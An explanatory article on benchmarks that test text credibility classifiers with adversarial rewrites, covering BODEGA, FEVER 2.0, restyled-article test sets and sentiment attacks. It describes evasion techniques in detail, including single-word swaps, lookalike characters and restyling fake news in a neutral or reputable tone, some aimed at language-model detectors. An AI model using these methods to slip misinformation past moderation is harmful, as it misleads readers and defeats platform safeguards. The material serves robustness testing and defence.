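# Benchmarks for adversarial attacks on text credibility classifiers

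## What it means to test a credibility classifier with adversarial examples

A credibility classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text as credible or non-credible, usually based on a numerical score. Non-credible text can be an invented news story, a sentence that relies on a propaganda technique, a rumour without a reliable source, or a claim that the available evidence contradicts. Developers train the model on texts that people have labelled and then apply it to new ones. An adversarial test measures how easily someone can change the model's labels by rewriting the texts. Evaluators run a program that makes small alterations to each text, and they record whether the label changes and how much of the original meaning remains.

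Large platforms use credibility classifiers to decide which posts to check, show less often or remove. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes a classifier that compared a post with past examples of false news and estimated how likely a fact-checker was to call it false. That estimate determined whether the post went to fact-checkers at all. Meta, as the company is now called, has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. For other countries, Meta's *How fact-checking works*, last updated in April 2025, describes a similar system, in which a post flagged by the technology as likely misinformation may appear lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. That system may not last, since AFP's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports a trial of user-written notes in 16 countries, which Meta intends as a replacement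 for fact-checkers. TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* also lists automated technology among the company's means of detection, along with user reports and tips from experts.

Moderation as a whole is becoming more automated. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of human moderation requests at Meta in 2025. Meta (2026) expects its newer systems to take over work in areas where adversaries constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

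### Why accuracy is not enough

The usual way to judge a classifier is to run it on a fixed set of labelled texts and count the correct answers. Companies report similar averages. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta says its AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10 percent more violations. Those figures cover moderation in general and don't show how well the systems handle a post that its author has revised after an earlier version was rejected.

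Adversarial testing is needed because people can reword a post to get it past a classifier. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, point out that users on a real platform produce the test data continuously, and that a malicious user whose text is blocked will probably modify it rather than give up. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of the 100 false posts in a test set. If the users who posted those 95 each find one rewording that gets through, all 100 false posts will be on the platform, but the classifier's accuracy on the test set won't change.

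The rewording can be slight. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, imagine a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" (similar messages circulated in Poland in 2020). A classifier trained on earlier messages of this kind would probably block it, so the actor replaces "approaching" with "coming". The headline is just as alarming to a reader, and if the classifier now lets it through, the attack has worked.

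### Terms and notation

The classifier under test is the *victim*. The *attacker* is a program that alters texts, standing in for a human author who wants a post to get past the classifier. Evaluators give the attacker an *attack set* of labelled texts held out from the victim's training data, and it tries to alter each one in turn. A *query* is one submission of a candidate text to the victim to see its output.

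In the notation of Przybyła and colleagues, x is an original text and y is its true label, assigned by human annotators (1 for non-credible, 0 for credible). The victim classifier f gives x the label f(x). It normally computes a score for how likely the text is to be non-credible and outputs 1 when the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. The attacker turns x into an altered text x*, and the label has changed if f(x*) differs from f(x).

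x* is an *adversarial example* only if the classifier's label changes while the correct label stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, expresses this as a requirement on the "should-be output". A rewrite that changes the right answer along with the model's answer defeats the purpose, since the model may have labelled a different text correctly.

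For factual claims, requiring that the correct label stay the same can be too weak a condition. The data that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion use includes the false claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica", which the victim has to compare with a Wikipedia passage about Bowie's worldwide sales. If an attacker deletes "only", the passage no longer refutes the claim, so the victim makes no mistake by changing its label. If the attacker instead replaces "Jamaica" with "Iceland", the claim is still false, but it is a different claim, and someone who wanted to spread the original has not done so.

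*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the same evidence refute the rewritten claim for the same reason as before. The rewrite may change the wording and style as long as it keeps the false proposition. More generally, a *valid rewrite* of any text, including propaganda and rumours, still says what the original said in every respect that decides its label. A valid rewrite may not succeed in changing the victim classifier's label, and a rewrite that does change it may be invalid.

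### Why text is harder than images

Adversarial examples became well known through image recognition. In 2013 researchers showed that adding specially prepared, barely perceptible noise to a picture could change the label a neural network gave it. Anyone could see that the altered picture showed the same thing as the original, so validity was hardly an issue.

Changes to text are harder to hide than changes to images. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can perceive any change to a text, and that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Text is also harder to attack mechanically. An attacker with access to an image model's internals can calculate which way to shift every pixel, then shift each one slightly. A word can only be kept or replaced, and the calculation may point to a spot where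 no real word exists. Most attacks on text therefore work by trying out substitutions.

An altered text can always be distinguished from the original, so researchers must specify which differences they will tolerate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes that a successful adversarial example must change the model's output and satisfy certain linguistic constraints. Depending on the context, these may concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original text, and whether a human reader would find the result suspicious.

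How much the wording matters depends on the task. For example, in an experiment by Alzantot and colleagues, a program replaced words in film reviews until a model misjudged whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers showed 100 of the altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the sentiment of the original. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23, so they noticed differences even though they could usually still identify the sentiment. A reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so several times, so the opinion can remain clear despite a few clumsy synonyms.

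Even a small edit to a one-sentence factual claim can change whether it is true, because its truth may depend on a single date or a "not". For the same reason, Meta's fact-checking programme generally does not extend a fact-checker's notice to posts that make a similar but not identical claim.

Readers can miss changes to individual characters more easily than changes to words, which are always visible. For instance, the digit 1 can replace the letter l without a reader noticing. In the 2024 exercise that Przybyła and colleagues describe, human judges mostly accepted texts with such lookalike characters as unchanged in meaning.

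### A worked case: "Despite" becomes "Given"

Przybyła and colleagues report an example from their tests. The text x is a sentence from a news article that opens with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and asserts that one cannot see the Trump administration as anything but firm with Russia. Professional annotators had marked a propaganda technique in it, so the true label y is 1.

The victim was a BiLSTM, a fairly small neural network that processes a text both forwards and backwards. It correctly labelled the sentence as propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. The attacker was BERT-ATTACK, a program that looks for influential words and uses a language model to suggest replacements. It tested 26 reformulations before it found one that worked. The successful version, x*, replaces "Despite" with "Given" and keeps every other word the same. The victim labelled this version as free of propaganda,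 with 54.65% certainty.

The two percentages refer to opposite labels. The victim's scores for the two labels add up to 100%, so its score for "propaganda" fell from 94.76% to 45.35%, just below the usual threshold. A filter that acts on the label alone would let this sentence through, as it would a sentence that the victim had labelled credible with near certainty.

Przybyła and colleagues count x* as a good adversarial example because the change in meaning is small. Replacing "despite" with "given" does turn the left's supposed hysteria from a reason against the conclusion into a reason for it. But the rewrite keeps the loaded phrase "the hysteria of the left" and the sweeping assertion that follows, which are the most likely reasons for the propaganda label. If so, the rewrite is valid for this task. The same substitution would be invalid if the task were to check whether one thing happened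 in spite of another or because of it.

A single case shows only that an adversarial rewrite exists for one sentence and one victim classifier. Evaluators need an attack set and fixed rules to measure how often an attacker finds such a rewrite, how many queries it takes, and how much the meaning changes.

### Three benchmarks

Piotr Przybyła, Alexander Shvets and Horacio Saggion built BODEGA ("Benchmark fOr aDversarial Example Generation in credibility Assessment") at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. A first version of their paper appeared in 2023, and the journal *Natural Language Processing* published it in 2024. According to Przybyła and colleagues, virtually every earlier study of attacks on misinformation detectors had used its own dataset, classifier and attack method, so nobody could compare the results. BODEGA has four tasks (hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact checking and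 rumours), each with an attack set of about 400 texts, and a common score that rewards changing the classifier's label and penalises distance from the original text. They designed it for comparing attack methods and for testing classifiers before deployment.

InCrediblAE turned BODEGA into a contest in 2024, as Task 6 of the CheckThat! evaluation lab at the CLEF conference. Six teams submitted altered texts. The organisers added a fifth classification task, on COVID-19 misinformation, and a third victim classifier, which they trained to resist attacks and revealed only a week before submissions. Przybyła and colleagues also had people judge a sample of the successful rewrites to check the automatic score.

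AtomEval, released in April 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is newer and covers only fact checking, where a classifier compares a claim with a fixed piece of evidence. Cen and colleagues observe that language models can now rewrite whole sentences fluently, which makes it easy to produce a text that resembles the original claim but asserts something else. Their method therefore breaks each claim into its basic factual statements and counts a changed label as a success only if the rewrite preserves them.

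### The steps of an evaluation

Taken together, the three benchmarks suggest an order of work. No single one of them covers every step in full.

1. Evaluators choose the tasks, the texts and the source of the labels. They train the victim on one portion of the texts and keep another portion back as the attack set.
2. They set the attacker's conditions: which changes of label count as success, what the attacker knows about the victim, and how many queries it may make.
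3. They fix the scoring rule, which has to weigh a changed label against the damage to the text.
4. The attacker works through the attack set and returns an x* for each x where it finds one. Evaluators repeat this with other attackers and other victims, so that they can compare both.
5. Human judges read a sample of the original and altered texts side by side and decide whether the meaning survived.
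6. For factual claims, an automatic check can extend that judgement to the full set of rewrites, provided that it agrees well enough with the human judges.
7. Whoever wants to use the result then has to work out how far it carries over to a classifier in service, where the platform may limit the number of attempts, retrain the model often and draw on signals other than the text.

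## Fixed test sets and live attacks

Evaluators can either prepare a *fixed set* of altered texts once and give it to every classifier, or run a *live attack*, in which a program submits candidate rewrites to a classifier and keeps changing them until the label changes or it runs out of tries. BODEGA is the main live benchmark for credibility classifiers. Many other tests use fixed sets, which range from hand-written claims to articles restyled by language models.

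### What each design measures and costs

A fixed test set measures how robust a classifier is to changes chosen in advance, such as typing errors or a switch to tabloid style. Every classifier is tested on the same texts, so a difference in scores can't be due to one classifier getting easier rewrites. The test takes one query per text. People need to check only once that the rewrites are valid, and that check still holds for classifiers tested later.

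A live attack measures how often one search method finds a rewrite that fools one victim classifier. The rewrites differ between victims, since one may change its label after a single changed word and another only after changes to half the text. Evaluators therefore have to score the damage to the text as well as the changed labels, and someone has to check for each victim whether the rewrites keep the original meaning. The search can also take many queries. In the "Despite" example, BERT-ATTACK needed 26 attempts for one sentence.

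Some methods need far more queries. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tried a program that learns rewriting rules from one model's mistakes. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of claims it learns from, so using 9,999 claims instead of 1,000 takes roughly 100 times as many queries. This increase raised the average error rate of the six systems they attacked only from 53.90% to 57.84%.

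### Why a fixed set gives only a lower bound

Suppose x is a false post that the victim labels correctly. Write R(x) for the valid rewrites of x in the fixed set, and V(x) for all the valid rewrites that an adversary could come up with. The fixed test exposes a weakness at x if some rewrite in R(x) changes the label. Everything in R(x) is also in V(x), so

share of posts with a successful rewrite in R(x) ≤ share of posts with a successful rewrite in V(x).

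A fixed test set can greatly understate the success rate of a live attack, because it usually holds only one or a few rewrites per text. If every rewrite independently had a 10% chance of changing the label, a test with one rewrite per post would measure a 10% success rate, while an adversary who tried 20 rewrites of each post would succeed on 88% of posts. Real rewrites of the same post aren't independent (a post full of telltale phrases will probably be caught after most small edits), so the success rate rises more slowly than this. It can't fall, because later attempts don't undo an earlier success.

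The inequality depends on the rewrites being valid. If a third of them aren't, the test may overstate the weakness.

A live attack also gives only a lower bound on the classifier's vulnerability, because a working rewrite may exist even if the attacker doesn't find one within its query limit. The bound is usually tighter than a fixed test set's, since the attacker uses the classifier's outputs to choose what to try next. But a live attacker that only swaps synonyms can miss a weakness that a fixed set of restyled articles would reveal.

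### FEVER 2.0: build it, break it, fix it

An early hand-designed test came out of a 2019 competition based on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a large dataset of one-sentence claims that people wrote using Wikipedia. A system has to find the relevant Wikipedia sentences and decide whether they support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information. Its FEVER score is the share of claims it labels correctly, but a correct "supported" or "refuted" label counts only if the system also returns a complete set of evidence sentences.

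*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a shared task with three phases. "Builders" submitted fact-checking systems. "Breakers" then each wrote up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels, to make those systems fail. "Fixers" received half of the claims and tried to repair the systems, while the organisers kept the other half for testing.

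The submitted claims formed a fixed set, but the breakers could test claims before submitting them. Twice a day, they could send 50 claims to the eight systems on the organisers' server and see each system's FEVER score. Writing the claims was therefore partly a live attack, although a score for a batch of 50 gave the breakers much less information than a score for each rewrite would have.

The organisers checked the claims by hand and counted one as correct if it was grammatical, carried the right label and followed the FEVER guidelines. Let c(a) be the share of correct claims from breaker a, and f(s, a) the FEVER score of system s on that breaker's claims. The two measures are then:

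- Potency of breaker a = c(a) × the average of 1 − f(s, a) over all systems s.
- Resilience of system s = the average of f(s, a) over all breakers a, with each breaker weighted by c(a).

TMLab won with a potency of 66.83% and a correctness rate of 84.81%. A team code-named NbAuzDrLqg had a potency of 51.54% and a correctness rate of 64.71%. Dividing potency by correctness gives average error rates of about 79% and 80%, so the two teams' claims were about equally hard for the systems. NbAuzDrLqg had a lower potency because the organisers rejected more than a third of its claims.

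Potency is measured from a perfect score, so it includes mistakes that the systems would have made anyway. In the earlier experiment on six systems, which introduced both measures, Thorne and colleagues found that unaltered FEVER claims had a potency of 43.46%. An automatic paraphraser caused the most errors, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were correct in a sample of about 100. Its potency was therefore 22.32%, about half that of the unaltered claims. Rules learned from a model's mistakes reached a potency of 36.15% at best, and hand-written rules reached 56.53%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hand-written rules could also negate a claim and reverse its label, but it shows that much of an attack's apparent strength can come from broken sentences.

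Resilience has a similar drawback, since a weak system scores low even if the attack has no effect. Papelo was the most resilient system in the competition, with a resilience of 37.31% and a score of 57.36% on the ordinary test. DOMLIN scored highest on the ordinary test, at 68.46%, and had a resilience of 35.82%. Only one team entered the fixing phase, and it raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%.

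On nine paraphrased claims, no system earned any points, although the systems gave the right label 43% of the time on average. Even when the label was right, they earned no points because they couldn't find the evidence. Label accuracy is therefore a better measure than points of whether a filter would let a false claim through.

### Tests in which the correct label changes

FEVER 2.0 allowed breakers to change a claim's meaning as long as they supplied the new label. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) gives an example from the rule-based attack that served as the competition's baseline. According to Wikipedia, Peter Yates directed the film *Bullitt* and Phillip D'Antoni produced it, so the claim that D'Antoni directed it is refuted. One rule only rearranges the words, and the claim is still refuted. Another produces "Bullitt is not a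 movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which the evidence supports, so a system that still predicts "refuted" is wrong.

They chose rules partly to save work. A person who writes each claim by hand can be confident of its grammar and label, but works slowly. One rule can rewrite thousands of claims and set their new labels, though the results may sound unnatural. A paraphrasing model gives more variety, but people have to check every label. The 65 rules reduced the tested systems' accuracy by 11 to 29 percentage points.

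Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, built a benchmark to test whether classifiers respond to meaning. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, on two datasets. LIAR contains statements by politicians, which they sorted into real and fake, and the Kaggle Fake-News dataset contains articles from the 2016 US presidential election. They then altered the test texts in three ways. They used a script to negate sentences by changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. They replaced politicians' names with random names from the other party in true statements that the swap would make false. They also removed adverbs such as "absolutely" and "completely" from fake statements, which should not change the label.

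| Alteration | What the classifier should do | Labels changed, LIAR | Labels changed, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | Change the label | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap politicians between parties | Change "real" to "fake" | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove intensifying adverbs | Keep the label | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The 0.3% result means that the Kaggle model hardly reacted when a text was changed to assert the opposite, though the same figure would be excellent for a classifier in a meaning-preserving attack. Flores and Hao acknowledge that their models may be unresponsive to all three alterations, in which case their stability when adverbs are removed is little evidence of robustness.

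The LIAR model changed its label more often, but it was only 57.5% accurate on the original statements, with two possible labels. Many of its scores may have been close to the threshold, where any edit can change the label. The Kaggle model was 98.8% accurate on the original texts, yet negation rarely changed its label, so it must have been using something other than what the sentences asserted.

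The negation test assumes that a fake text becomes real when a script negates it, which is doubtful because the opposite of an invented quotation is also invented. The script also misses many sentences, so a long article may be only partly negated. The party swap is more reliable because Flores and Hao hand-picked the statements that the new name would make untrue.

### Random edits to factual claims

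*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applies 16 kinds of small edit to the FEVER claims, all meant to leave the label unchanged. The edits include contractions, typos, repeated words, numbers written as words, and "LEET" spelling, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters ("5candal is a M3xican band"). The paper tests a BERT model trained for the task and three general language models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). Each model received the correct evidence along with the claim.

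Contractions lowered Mistral's accuracy only slightly, from 72.73% to 70.32% with no examples in its prompt. Heavy LEET spelling did far more harm, lowering BERT's accuracy from 94.01% to 48.65% and Mistral's, with a few worked examples in its prompt, from 83.82% to 42.98%. FactEval reports an attack success rate of 48.24% for BERT under heavy LEET spelling, which matches the relative fall in its accuracy. Calculated that way, the rate subtracts any wrong labels that the edits corrected, so the share of initially correct labels that changed may be higher.

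The program randomly chose which words to alter, without querying the model. Mamta and Cocarascu concede that it may often have altered words that didn't affect the decision. An attacker that first identified the important words should do at least as well with the same kinds of edit, so most of these figures understate what a live attack could achieve. The figure for shuffling a claim's words is an exception. Shuffling raised Llama's error rate considerably, but it can also turn "A defeated B" into "B defeated A", in which case a new label may be correct. FEVER 2.0 required grammatical claims, so it would also have rejected the typing errors.

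Developers can also prepare a classifier for a fixed test set. When Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT on altered claims, the success rate of the milder form of LEET spelling fell from 45.03% to 15.1%, but the rate for swapped letters barely changed, from 23.47% to 23.56%. A better score on a familiar kind of edit therefore may not mean the classifier handles other kinds better.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey presented at the EMNLP conference, covers 38 attacks on claims, of which 16 use newly written sentences and 22 alter words or characters. Most of the studies use FEVER, but they have no common set of models, measures or limits on how much an attacker may change, so their results are hard to compare. The survey leaves out fake-news detection but includes 13 attacks that tamper with the evidence and leave the claim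 unchanged. Tests built on rewritten claims can't show whether a system is vulnerable to these attacks.

### Articles restyled by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole article in a different voice, which is beyond an attacker that swaps single words. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, made test sets of this kind that later researchers have reused. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*, and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. The combinations make up four sets:

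| Style given to real news | Fake news as CNN | Fake news as *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| *National Enquirer* | Set A | Set B |
| *The Sun* | Set C | Set D |

The articles came from three datasets, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact has 450 articles on politics, GossipCop has 7,916 on celebrities, and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) has 7,500. The unreliable half of LUN consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. A fifth of each dataset served as test articles.

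Wu and colleagues ran 13 detectors on the original articles and on the restyled ones. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's articles that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct; 100 is perfect. On set A, the trained model RoBERTa fell from 82.12 to 52.47 on LUN, but only from 74.05 to 71.00 on GossipCop. The largest drop was 38 points, for LLaMA2-13B on LUN. The size of the drop depends on the dataset as well as the detector. Wu and colleagues suspect that LUN's distinctive genres lead detectors trained on it to rely heavily on style.

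Their own detector, SheepDog, was trained to give the same verdict on every version of an article, including versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in several tones. It scored 85.63 on set A of LUN, but without the rewritten training articles it scored 53.27, hardly better than plain RoBERTa. However, GPT-3.5 also wrote the test articles, so SheepDog had already been trained on plenty of that model's prose.

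In November 2026, Singh, Goyal and Sharma used the same sets to test language models with no training for the task (*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*). They asked LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether each article was real or fake. LLaMA's accuracy was about 87% on the original LUN articles, about 37% on sets A and B, and about 59% on sets C and D.

On the most damaging of its four sets, each of the nine pairings of model and dataset had an accuracy below 0.5, which is what guessing would give. The lowest accuracies on LUN were 0.371 for LLaMA, 0.407 for Qwen and 0.403 for Mistral. The models also remained highly confident, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would have missed many of the errors.

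A model that goes by style can score worse than chance because the rewriting makes fake articles sound respectable and real ones sound lurid. Fake news is rewritten the same way in sets A and C, which differ only in the tabloid that the real news imitates. LLaMA gets 37% right on one and 59% on the other, a difference of about 330 of the 1,500 test articles. Practically all of these extra errors should be real news that the model calls fake.

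It is unclear how often the disguised fake news got past LLaMA. Half the test articles are fake, and given the two accuracies, LLaMA could have caught anywhere from about 135 to 555 of the 750 disguised fakes. Singh and colleagues note that settling this would require separate error counts for real and fake news, which they leave to future work. Missing fake news and blocking real news both matter to a platform, but only the first shows that an author can get false news past the filter, and a publisher has little reason to restyle accurate reporting so that it gets blocked.

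### Changing the sentiment

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, January 2026) tests classifiers on articles rewritten by a language model, which was told to make them more positive, more negative or neutral without changing any facts. In the main test, real articles were made negative and fake ones positive. RoBERTa's F1 score fell from 81.33 to 59.82 on PolitiFact and from 74.05 to 57.96 on GossipCop. SheepDog fell from 89.92 to 78.44 on PolitiFact, despite being trained on different styles. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was not trained for the task, lost only about 5 points, but from a lower starting score of 72.66.

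They also gave LLaMA three versions of every test article, each with a single sentiment, and counted errors separately for real and fake news. Before the articles were rewritten, LLaMA correctly labelled 267 of the 792 fake articles in GossipCop and 633 of the 792 real ones. The last column in the table below shows the total number of correct labels, calculated from their counts.

| Version | Fakes it had caught, now called real | Real articles it had recognised, now called fake | All correct labels, of 1,584 |
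|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 900 |
| Positive | 26 | 260 | 829 |
| Negative | 34 | 299 | 866 |
| Neutral | 128 | 81 | 831 |

The positive and neutral versions reduce LLaMA's overall accuracy by almost the same amount. Positive rewriting causes it to label more real news as fake, while neutral rewriting causes it to miss nearly half of the fakes it previously caught. The second error is the one that helps someone spreading fake news.

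This partly explains an apparent conflict with Singh and colleagues, who also had articles rewritten in single tones. They found that objective and neutral versions did little harm, while sensational and emotional ones cut accuracy to between 0.58 and 0.83 of its original level. Tahmasebi and colleagues call neutral rewrites the hardest. In both experiments, though, the models seem to treat neutral prose as a sign of real news and emotional prose as a sign of fake news. An average over both classes can hide the fakes that a model misses in neutral prose, because the same tone helps it recognise real articles. The size of the effect still differs between the studies, perhaps because they used different versions of LLaMA and different rewrites.

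Neutral articles had the opposite effect on SheepDog. On PolitiFact it detected 97.77% of the neutral fakes, compared with 87.77% of the originals, but recognised only 68.88% of the real articles, down from 91.33%. On GossipCop it recognised only 7.26% of the real ones. Its F1 score fell on both datasets, but writing fake news in neutral prose would not have helped it evade detection.

### Does restyling keep the label valid?

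An article's original label still applies to its rewrite only if the rewrite keeps the facts the same, and few people have checked this. In the sentiment study, one expert compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, ten for each sentiment. The facts were preserved in all ten neutral rewrites but in only seven of the ten negative ones, mostly because the model had altered quotations. The main test rewrote every real article to be negative, so a detector that labels one of these rewrites fake may be correct if it contains a false quotation.

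Ten out of ten is encouraging but weak evidence, since the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about a quarter. Tahmasebi and colleagues also asked LLaMA to compare the facts in each pair of articles. Its agreement with the expert, corrected for chance, was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they conclude that LLaMA can't yet replace human judges. AtomEval, by Cen and colleagues, automates a stricter check, but for single claims, and an article may contain dozens.

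The SheepDog sets carry a higher risk of wrong labels. The prompt specified a publisher's style but included no instruction to keep the facts, and a model imitating the *National Enquirer* may well exaggerate. Wu and colleagues report that language models generally kept the content when they changed an article's tone, but this doesn't establish that every label still holds.

Whether an article's label still holds after restyling also depends on why the article got that label. A false claim that a plant extract cures cancer is still false when rewritten in the style of CNN. But rewriting propaganda in neutral prose may remove the loaded language that led to its label. LUN's unreliable articles include both hoaxes and propaganda, so the same restyling could be valid for some articles but not others.

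### Rewrites that change the facts

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system first released in January 2026, starts from real news and deliberately makes it false. A language model keeps an article's tone and general events but replaces a name, distorts a number, reverses an outcome, invents a cause or adds a made-up detail. In one example, the cause of an explosion is still unknown in the original, but the model attributes it to a faulty gas line. The correct label changes from real to fake, so a detector that keeps the old label has failed, as with Flores and Hao's party swaps. RADAR's results therefore can't be compared with attack success rates from benchmarks that preserve meaning.

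The attacker adapts during training. In each of five rounds, it writes 500 fake articles, and the detector, which is based on DeBERTa, trains on them. The attacker then receives a list of words that looked suspicious, the reasons the detector caught an article, and examples of fakes that got through. The detector can also look up related news reports, which gives it some chance of detecting an altered fact.

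Ma and colleagues measure detector performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random real article as more credible than a random fake one. Guessing gives 50%. With access to related reports, RADAR reached between 74.18% and 75.58%, depending on the attacking model. A detector trained once on the same number of fakes from an attacker that never adapted reached between 64.10% and 71.29%. Without the related reports, RADAR reached only 59.67% to 68.43%, as one might expect when style reveals so little about whether an article is real.

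These figures come from fixed test articles, although RADAR trained against a live attacker. RADAR scored between 69.20% and 69.59% on another set, written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which played no part in the training. That model didn't go through RADAR's rounds of feedback, so an attacker that kept adapting to the finished detector might well push the score lower.

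## Choosing the tasks, labels and texts

Labelling texts for credibility is slow and requires trained people, so Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA's four tasks from corpora that other researchers had already labelled. These corpora, and the one behind InCrediblAE's COVID-19 task, differ in text length and number of possible labels. They must all be put into one form for the benchmark, a text with one of two labels.

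| Task | One text is | "Non-credible" means | Training texts | Attack set | Share non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | a news article | it comes from a hyperpartisan outlet | 60,235 | 400 | 50.00% |
| Propaganda | a sentence from a news article | it contains a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 | 29.42% |
| Fact checking | a claim with Wikipedia evidence | the evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 | 51.27% |
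| Rumours | a Twitter thread | the first post contains a rumour | 8,694 | 415 | 32.68% |
| COVID-19 | a tweet, judged against a known false claim | the tweet supports the claim | 1,130 | 595 | 42.55% |

Only in fact checking and the COVID-19 task does the label depend on whether a particular statement is true.

### Where the labels come from

The hyperpartisan articles come from a 2019 SemEval competition on detecting news with an extreme political slant. Journalists from BuzzFeed and the website MediaBiasFactCheck.com had assessed the bias of whole outlets, and each article received its outlet's label. BODEGA uses a tenth of the competition's training articles and counts both left-wing and right-wing outlets as non-credible. The classifier has no outside source to check facts against, so it can only learn how each kind of outlet writes.

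For the propaganda corpus, professional annotators marked the exact words in 371 newspaper articles that used any of 14 techniques, such as name-calling or flag-waving. Przybyła and colleagues split the articles into sentences and labelled a sentence non-credible if it overlapped with a marked passage. This discards the position of the technique within the sentence, so an evaluator can't tell from the label alone whether a rewrite altered the marked words or only the words around them.

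The fact-checking task joins each FEVER claim to its Wikipedia evidence. Przybyła and colleagues left out the claims marked "not enough information" to get two classes. But a rewrite can bring the missing class back. If an attacker alters the passage about David Bowie so that it no longer mentions worldwide sales, the evidence may neither support nor refute the claim that he only sold records in Jamaica, and neither of the classifier's two labels would be correct.

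The rumour threads come from a dataset in *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation* (Han, Gao and Ciravegna, 2019). They concern six events between 2013 and 2015, including the Boston marathon bombings and the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. BODEGA joins the first post and the replies into one continuous text, but the label depends only on the first post.

The COVID-19 task is harder to trace. Przybyła and colleagues cite two earlier works as its basis. For *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021), Jiang, Song and colleagues took 90 claims that professional fact-checkers had rejected and retrieved the 20 most relevant tweets for each. Nine volunteers sorted the tweets into eight categories, with three people judging each tweet. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.67. For *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus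 Misinformation* (2023), Mu, Jiang and colleagues used three classes (misinformation, debunk and irrelevant) and added about 10,000 tweets that they had labelled with the help of an existing classifier.

The InCrediblAE organisers merged "debunk" and "irrelevant" into one credible class. Their COVID-19 task has 1,725 tweets, about 734 of them non-credible. The volunteers' dataset has 1,722 tweets, with only 522 in its main misinformation category, so the two can't be identical. Some of the task's labels may therefore not come from the volunteers.

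### Labels that don't fit the text

An outlet's label can be wrong for an individual article, since a hyperpartisan site may also publish a plain weather report. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) uses data from the same competition but leaves out its 754,000 publisher-labelled articles because the labels are too noisy. It uses a much smaller set in which three annotators judged each article. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), which introduces a Dutch news corpus, argues instead that publisher labels are quick and cheap to collect and add more information than noise.

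Wrong labels can distort an attack's score. Suppose a benchmark labels articles by outlet, so an accurate weather report from a non-credible outlet is labelled non-credible. If the victim classifier initially gives the same label, but replacing one word with a synonym changes its output to credible, the benchmark records a successful attack, although the new output describes the article better. Restricting the attack to texts that the victim first classified correctly doesn't remove such cases, because "correctly" only means in agreement with the outlet's label.

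A rumour may turn out to be true. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) released journalists' verdicts on the hand-labelled threads that Han and colleagues started from. Of the 458 rumour threads about *Charlie Hebdo*, 193 were true, 116 were false and 149 remained unverified. *ISBC* (2026), which still uses this corpus, reports 1,008 true rumours among 1,972 across five events. If an attack makes the classifier accept a true rumour, the benchmark counts this as a success, even though no falsehood has got past the filter.

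Many threads in the rumour task also have no human label. To enlarge the corpus, Han and colleagues measured how similar unlabelled tweets were to short summaries of known rumours. They labelled a tweet a rumour if it scored at least 0.8018 against any summary, and a non-rumour if it scored below 0.266 against all of them. The enlarged dataset has 812 *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, compared with 458 in the hand-labelled one, so this method must have labelled at least 354 of them. Przybyła and colleagues mention this step, but they also say that experts assigned the labels in all four tasks.

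The similarity method can match a tweet to a different claim. It labelled a tweet reporting that a 20-year-old student was among the hostages at a kosher shop in Paris as a rumour, because the tweet had a similarity score of 0.8123 with "A baby is among the hostages in the Kosher market". The student story may have been a rumour too, but its resemblance to the baby story doesn't show whether it had a reliable source. The hand-sorted tweets also contain oddities, such as a news outlet's correction of the report that Sydney's airspace had closed, which was filed under that rumour.

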